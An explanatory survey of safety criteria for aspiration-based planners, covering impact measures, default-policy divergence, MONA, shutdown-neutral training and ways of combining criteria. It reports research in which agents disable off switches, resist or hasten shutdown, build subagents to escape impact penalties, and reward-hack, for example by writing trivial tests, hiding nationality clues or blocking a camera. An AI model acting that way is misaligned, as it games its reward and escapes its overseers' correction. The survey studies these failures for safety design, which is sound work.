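A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It fails in a task where the agent has to push a box aside and cannot exactly undo either available push. Both pushes get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route, which wedges the box in a corner. Relative reachability gives the corner a higher penalty because a box stuck there makes many more states unreachable. In the experiments, it led the agent to choose the safer push.

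The measure still increases slowly with the amount of damage. Suppose the states of a room differ only in which of its vases are intact, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999, only about twice the penalty for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people, but the designer would then again need to know what people value.

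Relative reachability penalizes the loss of options, whereas preferring low disordering potential can encourage it. For example, burning down the market lowers the disordering potential but makes many states unreachable. Relative reachability also doesn't let a new option make up for a lost one. An agent that replaced the sushi with a vase might have as many options as before, but it would still incur a penalty for every state that requires the sushi.

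The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. A designer would also have to adapt it to Dima and colleagues' planner. That planner assumes that no state ever recurs, so a return to an earlier state would have to mean the same arrangement of objects at a later time.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reason in *Conservative Agency* that breaking a vase or a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer intends. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

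Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that has been switched off can't pursue anything, so disabling its off switch increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents using the baseline of no action since the start, those penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

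Delayed effects matter here too. Suppose a robot will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives one unit of reward for every step the robot is on. If the robot waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing single actions gives a difference of only 1. With a discount factor of 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with staying passive until shutdown gives a difference of 250.

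Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. An AUP agent that simulated futures with a correct model got the best outcome in all five, but a version without a model disabled the off switch. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in a task with a crate.

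The weight λ had to be moderate. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, but this also ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and incurred a penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. An aspiration-based planner that used the same measure to choose its candidate actions wouldn't have this problem, because whether it meets its goal does not depend on which candidates it prefers.

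Larger tests used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells on a grid live, die and spread by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and stated that reachability and attainable utility measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small neural network to compress scenes from random play into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

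The agent's task was to create or remove certain patterns, and its side effects were disturbances to green cells that the reward ignored. The researchers compared AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone, and with a penalty on distance from the starting state:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Penalty on distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
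| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

In the three tasks where little changed by itself, the simple distance penalty prevented side effects at least about as well as AUP. It failed in the task with random new cells, where the agent wandered erratically. AUP handled that task well, but the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. When the researchers raised the weight on the penalty, the agents became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

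AUP protects the agent's abilities, which may differ from those of the people around it. If the robot buys the last apples at the market and can get more elsewhere, it loses little, but a neighbor without a car may get none. Heitzig's later work instead measures the power of the people affected.

For agents that operate computers, evaluators can also judge disruption case by case. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a rubric that scores collateral impact from 1 (severe unnecessary damage) to 5 (nothing valuable or necessary was broken). For example, an agent has low impact if it removes only an infected user's files and then checks that critical software is intact. The rubric requires no baseline or list of states, but the evaluator must know what is valuable, a requirement that AUP was meant to avoid.

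### Helpers that escape the measure

A measure of what one agent does or could do may not cover a second agent that the first one builds. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, describes how this could undermine penalties such as AUP. The agent builds a subagent that pursues the same goal, then does nothing itself. A penalty that compares the agent's latest action with inaction is zero from then on, whatever the subagent does. The subagent can also control what the agent can attain, for example by restraining it when it would otherwise become too powerful. Armstrong adds in an appendix that a powerful subagent has many ways to do this and so keep the penalty very low.

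Simulating later inaction is a partial remedy. The simulated future includes what the subagent will do, so the agent is penalized for creating it. But *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that the penalty then forbids increasing certain rewards, rather than having the power to increase them. The subagent could therefore acquire that power as long as it didn't use it.

Disordering potential has a similar gap. If the robot sets up a powerful machine that it can predict but no longer influence, the machine adds nothing to the entropy that the robot could cause.

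Armstrong's argument concerns agents that maximize reward minus a penalty and so gain by escaping the penalty. An aspiration-based planner has less to gain, because a modest goal such as buying a few apples doesn't require unlimited power. But if the planner strictly minimized one of these measures, it would still have a reason to build any subagent that lowered the measured value.

### Staying close to a default policy

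Designers can avoid defining disruption altogether by having the planner act much as people usually do. Dima and colleagues suggest learning a default policy π₀ from people or other agents doing similar tasks, then measuring the planner's departure from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a)·log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The planner adds up the expected divergence over the remaining steps. The probability of taking a candidate action isn't yet known when the planner proposes it, so Dima and colleagues use an estimate such as 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of metrics. If the planner ignores later steps and makes a softmin choice with β = 1, this amounts to drawing candidates from the default policy. An action that people take on half of all trips is then 50 times as likely to become a candidate as one they take on 1% of trips. An action they never take has an infinite loss,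 so the planner never proposes it.

A small divergence doesn't always mean moderate behavior. Suppose people buy three apples on 90% of trips and six on almost all the others, but once in a million trips somebody orders a truckload of 20,000. The household wants an average of five. The robot could buy six apples on two trips out of three and three on the rest, for a divergence of 0.93. It could also shop as people do but order the truckload about once in 12,000 trips. That policy has the same average and a divergence of only 0.0003, so a planner that minimized divergence would choose it over the first. The variance criterion would strongly discourage the second policy because the truckload makes its variance very large.

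Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If a policy gives values above t a total probability of c/t, those values contribute at least c to the average. As t increases, the divergence from the default needed to do this shrinks toward zero. The average can therefore be arbitrarily high while the policy stays arbitrarily close to the default.

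Their main concern is a reward that equals true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a very high reward through rare, huge errors without being any more useful than the default policy. If true value and error are independent and both have light tails, a KL penalty allows true value to grow. They find the same contrast for an agent that picks at random among options whose measured value exceeds a threshold. They compare this agent to a satisficer. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value of its choices returns to what it would be without selection as the threshold rises. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

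The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They searched for text that Starling 7B-alpha, a model that scores chatbot answers, would rate unusually highly. Using the highest-rated text from this search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

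### When the default policy is a guess

A default policy learned from people is only a model of what they would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how an agent can exploit the model's uncertainty. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's past actions and gives simpler ones more weight.

In the proof, each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that people will pursue high reward by any means. Both fit the past data equally well, so if describing the twin takes Δ more bits, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then follow the twin's plan while diverging from the imitator by roughly Δ bits at most. If the event and the plan are simple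 to describe, Δ is small, even if no person would ever behave that way. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone silent, the original model was also likely to stay silent.

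With 10 nats, the agent went silent less consistently. Even this budget allows behavior that the original model would produce only about once in 22,000 times, and the researchers doubt that real teachers ignore their students that often. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't reduce the share of empty replies.

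These agents maximized a reward, unlike an aspiration-based planner. But the household's robot could face the same uncertainty on the first day the market is closed, when an imitator trained on ordinary trips might assign non-negligible probability to many strange ways of getting apples. The divergence criterion would then do little to rule them out.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. Suppose three explanations remain for how people get to the market:

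| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the pavement | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Take the bus | 10% | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| Cross the flowerbeds | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The cautious probabilities add up to 60%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 40% of the time. If one of the explanations is correct, any policy with a finite divergence from this imitator avoids everything that people would never do. An earlier result shows that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time. The ideal version cannot be computed in practice, and Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation to test.

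## Preferring short plans

A planner with less time can do less damage, so a designer might want it to prefer short plans. But "short" can mean that the task ends after a few steps, that the planner considers only near-term consequences, or that the plan has a short description. A plan can be short in one of these senses but not another. For example, "keep walking north" has a short description but could take a year to carry out.

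An agent that finishes early has less time to gather resources and fewer chances to make a mistake. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, at least one error occurs in about 10% of 10-step plans and 63% of 100-step plans. A short horizon also removes some of the motive for gathering resources, because resources pay off later. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when they discount future rewards very little. A plan with a short description is also easier for people to review.

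Dima and colleagues don't list any form of shortness among their criteria. But their planner requires every episode to end, and their disordering potential tends to favor ending early, because an agent with fewer steps left can cause less disorder.

### Fewer steps can mean more force

Suppose the household's robot has to carry a crate of apples down a hallway blocked by a vase. It can push through in one step, which breaks the vase. It can also put the crate down, move the vase aside and carry the crate through, which takes three steps. If the planner's loss is a penalty c for each step, pushing through has the lower loss. With a softmin choice and βc = 1, the robot breaks the vase 88% of the time. If the loss also includes a penalty D for breaking the vase, moving the vase aside has the lower loss when D is greater than 2c.

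A hard limit of three steps allows both plans and leaves the choice to other criteria, while a limit of two rules out the careful plan. Limits cause more trouble when the robot can't be sure how long a plan will take. Suppose each attempt to move the vase fails one time in five and the robot has to try again, so the careful plan takes 3.25 steps on average. In the table, the robot must deliver the crate. It breaks the vase as rarely as it can under the limits, and minimizes its expected loss under the penalties.

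| Rule | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|
| At most two steps | 100% |
| At most three steps | 20% |
| At most four steps | 4% |
| At most three steps on average | 11% |
| Penalty c per step, with D above 2.25c | 0% |
| Penalty c per step, with D below 2.25c | 100% |

Under the three-step limit, a robot whose first attempt fails has one step left and can only push through. A step penalty doesn't cause this haste, because the steps already taken no longer affect the choice, but the penalty protects the vase only if the designer thought to include D. An aspiration-based planner could count steps as another metric and cap the average. A cap of 3.25 or more would let the robot always take the careful plan.

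The same conflict arises in two of the gridworlds described earlier, where a step penalty would encourage the agent to leave doors open or wedge a box in a corner.

Reinforcement learning often shortens plans by discounting later rewards. *IterResearch* (2025) uses a discount factor of 0.995 per step to train agents that research answers to questions. The third step of a successful five-step search then earns 7.8% more than the third step of a successful 20-step search. Discounting reduced the average search length by 5.7%. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a "length tax", since even a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward. Looking down a hallway before entering it would be such a turn, so discounting can discourage safety checks as well as wasted effort.

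If the discount applies per action, an agent can also shorten its plan by taking bigger actions. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, discounting favors longer-lasting actions, which produce larger movements. The paper treats this as an advantage because it helps the agent explore, but it is a drawback for safety because the agent decides less often and does more per decision.

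### Short horizons and MONA

The best evidence on short horizons comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximizes only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer expects them to.

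The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The researchers at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary training in three environments:

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA training |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | Wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
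| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Hid clues to the nationality in the wording | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The agents in the first two tasks were based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each episode had two steps. In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could gain by using nationality without the monitor detecting it. In one example, the ordinary agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Both methods used the same reward signals, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized.

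The camera task also illustrates the weakness of step penalties. Each step subtracted 0.01 from the reward and each box added 1, so a second box justified a detour of up to 100 steps. According to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, episodes last at most 50 steps, so the penalty was too small to deter the detour. Heath also reports that, in the original researchers' released data for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behavior in 99.9%.

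MONA agents earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, and they don't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. In the camera task, lengthening the horizon tended to improve performance but also made reward hacking more likely. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well.

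The method doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. A MONA agent could still write code that simply returns the expected answer to each test, and a short-sighted robot could still push through the vase. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the overseer's current approval. Reward hacking also returned in the loan task when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy.

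Heath tested whether a learned model could replace the exact approval signal in the camera task. The best run produced no reward hacking, but only 11.9% of episodes showed the intended behavior. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because cheating requires pushing two boxes, which an agent that can barely push one is unlikely to manage.

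An aspiration-based planner can't simply adopt a short horizon, because its guarantee depends on working backward from the end of the episode to calculate what it can achieve. Its secondary criteria can be short-sighted, though. Dima and colleagues distinguish *myopic* versions, which use quantities the planner already has, from *farsighted* ones, which depend on its later actions. The quick estimate of variance described earlier is myopic. It gave the robot no reason to lock the pantry, but it also didn't account for the unreliability of the bus.

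### Short descriptions

MONA relies on an overseer who can judge each step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately. They suspect that a series of steps is harder to judge than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens between steps. If a plan allows for three possible events after each of five steps, a reviewer has 3⁵ = 243 sequences of events to consider.

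A short plan can still be hard to review. "Run the program in this file" is short, but the reviewer has to read the program. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner won't detect it, which makes the code shorter and harder to check. Description length also depends on the vocabulary, since a designer can give any plan a one-word name. A planner that favored short descriptions would need a fixed language whose terms people already understand.

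### No preference about length

Favoring short episodes can backfire if the episode ends when somebody switches the agent off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that such an agent might sacrifice other goals to hasten its shutdown, for example by behaving badly on purpose. An agent that prefers long episodes might resist shutdown. A fixed shutdown timer would help, but they doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

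One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where length means the time until shutdown. The agent chooses a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. It may still prefer to finish its task early, so this training doesn't determine which of the two ways past the vase it takes.

The training groups many runs of the same small gridworld into a series. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run i, a coin of value c earns

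λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent chose the longer of two lengths in the first two runs. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for the long length and 1.11 for the short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't take turns, and its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability.

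In the main gridworld, agents trained this way pressed the button about half the time, whereas agents rewarded only for coins almost always pressed it. The agents trained this way collected 90% of the value available at their chosen length, compared with 94% for those rewarded only for coins.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on gridworlds they hadn't seen in training. The new agents collected 74% of the available value, and ordinary agents 64% to 67%. The researchers suspect that random choice reduced overfitting. A forum post on the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds results for two small language models, which had to choose between options described in words:

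| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |

The second measure uses a kind of question the training didn't include. In one example, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by one point. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that is neutral about length should decline. The trained models declined more often, but Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score at both lengths. These were multiple-choice questions,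 so they don't show how a model would act during a long task.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that longer runs are often worth more, so the loss from neutrality has no upper limit. If a short run yields one coin and a long run 99, a neutral agent averages 50, while an agent that always extends the run gets 99. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score is calculated by comparing only runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins better match the ordinary meaning of "useful". They expect neutral agents in the real world to act like someone who cannot affect their chance of dying at each moment and works well in whatever time they have. This answers the worry about idle or careless agents, but such an agent would still turn down a worthwhile extension that required any sacrifice.

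None of the experiments with MONA or random lengths used an aspiration-based planner. An aspiration can itself create a preference about plan length. Suppose a short shopping trip yields at most three apples and a long one at most six. If the robot chooses each length half the time, it can average at most 4.5 apples. If the household asks for an average of five, the robot must make the long trip at least two-thirds of the time, which gives it a reason to avoid being called home early. The household could instead set a separate target for each length, such as two apples for a short trip and five for a long one.

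## Combining several safety criteria

A preference for predictable results gives the household's robot a reason to lock the pantry, and a preference for short plans gives it a reason to break the vase. A penalty on disruption would count against both actions, so a designer may want to combine several criteria. But combining them doesn't correct the flaws of criteria that cover only the next step.

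### A week of apples

Heitzig describes an agent that has seven days to increase its stock by 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six apples a day. A moderate plan would be to harvest two a day. Heitzig tried two simple scores meant to keep the agent moderate.

Let r be the number of apples still needed, a the number harvested today, and k the number of days left after today. Over those k days, the agent can change its stock by anything from −6k to 6k. The scores are

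extremity of the aspiration = ((r − a)/(6k))²,

extremity of the daily change = (a/6)².

Both run from 0 for moderate to 1 for extreme. The table shows what happens if the agent minimizes one of them, or a combination, afresh each day:

| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Extremity of the aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the daily change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
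| Sum of both, as squared numbers of apples | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more in the last three days |
| Sum of both, as scores from 0 to 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |
| Total extremity of the daily changes over the week | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The extremity of the aspiration measures only how demanding the rest of the task will be. Harvesting six apples on the first day leaves eight and scores 0.05, while harvesting two leaves 12 and scores 0.11. The agent therefore works as hard as it can and then rests. The extremity of the daily change does not account for the rest of the task, so the agent does nothing for four days. On the fifth day it has to harvest at least two apples, because it can gather at most 12 on the last two days.

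Heitzig says that adding the two scores produces the path that starts 6, 4, 2, 1, but the calculation adds squared numbers of apples, (r − a)² + a². On the first day, this gives 100 for harvesting six apples and 106 for harvesting five. Adding the scores as defined above instead makes the agent put off most of the work, because harvesting nothing on the first day scores 0.151 and harvesting one apple scores 0.158.

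Neither sum weights the future correctly. If the agent spreads the remaining apples evenly over k days, each daily change has an extremity of ((r − a)/(6k))², equal to that of the aspiration. The sum of the scores counts this extremity once instead of once for each of the k days, so it penalizes postponing work too little. The sum in apples in effect counts it k² times, or 36 times on the first day, so the agent hurries. Counting it k times gives the total for the whole week, and the agent harvests two apples a day.

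This correction is simple only because every day is alike and the harvest is certain. In general, the planner has to work backward through its model, as it does to compute the variance or the disordering potential. Heitzig also attributes the failures mainly to the scores covering only one step ahead.

### Sums and limited trade-offs

Dima and colleagues combine criteria with a weighted sum inside a softmin choice. If g_j(a) is the loss of action a on criterion j, and α_j is that criterion's weight, the planner draws a candidate with probability proportional to

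exp(−β·Σ_j α_j·g_j(a)).

The exponential turns the sum into a product, so each criterion multiplies the odds between two actions by its own factor. If the variance criterion makes locking the pantry 20 times as likely as leaving it open, and the disruption criterion makes it one-twentieth as likely, the two cancel and the robot locks the pantry half the time.

A weighted sum of criteria, like a weighted sum of metrics, allows unlimited trade-offs. It also requires a common scale. Variance may be measured in squared apples and disruption in lost options, so the designer has to convert them to a common unit or rescale each to run from 0 to 1.

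Even with a common scale, a weighted sum can exclude compromises. Suppose three actions have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two criteria. If the weights add up to 1, the third action always scores 0.6 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights makes the compromise the preferred action.

To limit trade-offs, Heitzig suggests a CES function. The name stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", and economists use such functions to describe how easily one input can replace another. For losses L_i between 0 and 1 and weights b_i that add up to 1, the combined loss is

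L = 1 − (Σ_i b_i·(1 − L_i)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ limits trade-offs in the same way as the exponent in Xiong and Singh's target sets for language models. At ρ = 1 the function is a weighted sum, and as ρ approaches minus infinity, L approaches the largest of the losses.

Suppose that locking the pantry has a loss of 0 for variance and 0.8 for disruption, while locking away half the apples has a loss of 0.45 for each. With equal weights, the combined losses are:

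| ρ | Lock the pantry | Lock away half the apples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Minus infinity (worst criterion) | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The formula's result depends heavily on how the designer rescales the losses. At ρ = −1, any action with a loss of 1 on one criterion has a combined loss of 1, however well it does on the others. If the designer assigns 1 to the worst available action on each criterion, a trivial difference can be decisive. For example, ten routes to the market might cause almost the same disruption, but the one that causes slightly more than the rest would get the worst possible combined loss.

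The worst-criterion rule allows no trade-offs, but it can ignore most of the criteria. If every available action has a loss of 0.9 for disordering potential, the rule ranks them equally unless another loss exceeds 0.9. An action that also breaks a vase, with a disruption loss of 0.8, would rank the same as one that breaks nothing.

### Filters and priority orders

Heitzig also suggests applying the criteria one after another. The planner might keep only the actions whose loss on the first criterion lies in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and the worst available action. It then filters the remaining actions by the next criterion and makes a softmin choice based on the last one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a similar scheme, in which each layer keeps the actions within a tolerance of the best.

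A filter compares actions on one criterion at a time, so the criteria don't need a common scale. A worse score on one criterion can be traded for a better score on another only within the filter's tolerance. But the cutoff depends on the worst action available. If three actions have losses of 0, 1 and 2, a filter that keeps the lowest tenth of the range has a cutoff of 0.2 and passes only the first. If an action with a loss of 100 becomes available, the cutoff rises to 10 and all three of the original actions pass.

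Filters also make the planner's choice less random. If they reduce 100 actions to five, those five are on average 20 times as likely to be chosen as they would be under uniform choice among all 100. If the filters favor harmful actions by mistake, much of the protection that random choice provides is lost.

With no tolerance, a series of filters becomes a strict priority order, which researchers call lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. The second criterion matters only when actions tie on the first. Ties are rare for quantities such as variance, so the lower criteria would seldom affect the choice. A planner that put variance first would lock the pantry to reduce variance by 0.01, even if this harmed the household.

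Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn to follow such an order. They prove that their step-by-step filter leads to the correct policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the differences between the values of different actions. They call this condition "quite strong", since a designer generally can't know in advance how small the tolerance must be. For larger tolerances, they bound the eventual loss on each of the two highest priorities by τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ the discount factor. If γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 at each step can lead to a total loss of up to 10 on each of them.

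A designer can also define tolerance by a fixed threshold. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with slack, such as getting there at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip. A threshold doesn't shift when a terrible action becomes available, but there may be no action that meets it, whereas slack always leaves at least one action.

Thresholds can also make a learning agent miss its goal. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze where the agent's primary objective is to reach the exit and its secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles. It gets a reward only at the exit. If the agent discounts later rewards, only the final move meets the threshold, so the agent ignores the bad tiles on every earlier move. Without discounting, every move that leaves the exit reachable meets the threshold, so the agent never has to go to the exit.

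The newer method adjusts the whole policy instead of filtering single actions. In two maze tasks where the older method fails, the newer one found policies with a 90% success rate in seven of ten training runs on one task and four of ten on the other. An aspiration-based planner doesn't have the older method's problem, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how it filters candidate actions.

More recent work tries to do without thresholds. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that existing methods for continuous actions require thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, and that even extreme weights don't guarantee that higher priorities are maintained. Their method changes the policy in the direction closest to the one the lowest priority favors, among those that make no higher priority worse to a first approximation. If the objectives conflict completely, no such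 direction exists and training stalls. The method then drops the lowest priorities from that update until some improvement is possible.

Researchers have also applied priority orders to language models. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each answer on several ranked objectives, then uses a specialist model to correct the answer on the highest-ranked objective where it falls short. If the correction conflicts with a higher-priority specialist, the method modifies the correction.

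### Predictability against randomness

The choice of rule matters most when criteria conflict, as low variance and random choice often do. Suppose a stall sells up to six single apples and the household wants three on average. The robot could buy exactly three, or choose with equal probability from a range centered on three. The last two columns rescale each criterion so that the best of the four policies scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

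| Apples bought | Variance | Entropy | Loss for variance | Loss for lack of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0 to 6 | 4 | 1.95 | 1 | 0 |

A weighted sum can favor any of these policies. If the weights add up to 1, the robot always buys three apples when variance has a weight above 0.77, and chooses from the full range when that weight is below 0.26. With equal weights it buys two to four, as it does under the worst-criterion rule.

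When criteria are applied as filters, their order affects the result. If the robot first keeps the policies with a variance loss of at most 0.2 and then picks the most random one, it buys two to four apples. If it filters by randomness first and then picks the policy with the lowest variance, it buys one to five. With a cutoff of 0.1, the first filter leaves only one policy, so the second criterion has no effect. That policy is always buying three apples if the robot filters by variance first, and using the full range if it filters by randomness first.

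The robot can partly avoid the conflict by randomizing something that the metrics don't record. If it picks one of ten routes at random and always buys three apples, its choices have an entropy of 2.30, more than any policy in the table, and the number of apples has zero variance. A designer could therefore reward randomness in how the robot does the task while asking for a predictable result.

### Loss terms and the choice of weights

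The SatisfIA project's code library uses a weighted mixture of criteria. Its documentation lists these terms, among others, each with an adjustable coefficient:

- the variance of the Total;
- the squared deviation of the relative aspiration from 0.5, the middle of the achievable range;
- "messing potential", another name for disordering potential;
- the entropy of the agent's behavior;
- the KL divergence from a reference policy;
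- the squared-width measure of power;
- other safety losses that the user supplies;
- random noise.

The deviation from 0.5 is, up to a constant factor, the extremity of the aspiration, which made the apple-gathering agent harvest six apples on each of the first two days. Dima and colleagues mention a further criterion for planners with an imperfect model, preferring actions that teach the planner about the world. This criterion would often conflict with staying close to a default policy, since the planner learns most from actions people rarely take.

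No published study appears to have compared different weightings of these terms in an aspiration-based planner. The closest evidence is from Smith and colleagues, who compared a threshold on impact with an equally weighted sum in four grid tasks. They repeated the tests with the impact signal multiplied by various factors, which for the weighted sum is the same as changing the weight on impact.

Another rule in their comparison was a soft version of the worst-criterion rule, which transforms each objective before adding them up. A gain of x counts as log(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − e^x, so a gain of 3 adds 1.4 and a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. The table shows average scores during learning, with the threshold and the soft rule at the original scale:

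| Task | Sum, impact × 1 | Sum, impact × 10 | Sum, impact × 100 | Threshold | Soft worst-criterion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | −0.47 | 5.75 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Box | −14.97 | −14.95 | 10.86 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 5.61 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 28.72 | 27.42 | 27.09 | 27.99 |

The weighted sum did at least as well as the threshold in all four tasks when impact got 100 times the weight. Its poor results at equal weights therefore came more from the weights than from adding up the objectives. The soft rule was also sensitive to scale. Multiplying impact by 10 raised its score in the box task to 10.92, while multiplying it by 100 lowered the score to 3.76.

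These agents maximized their combined objective, so the scores don't carry over directly to a planner that makes a softmin choice among acceptable actions. Smith and colleagues could also check the weights against their separate measure of performance. A designer can tune weights this way against known hazards, but not against the unforeseen ones that general safety criteria are supposed to cover.

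## Checking whether optimization has returned

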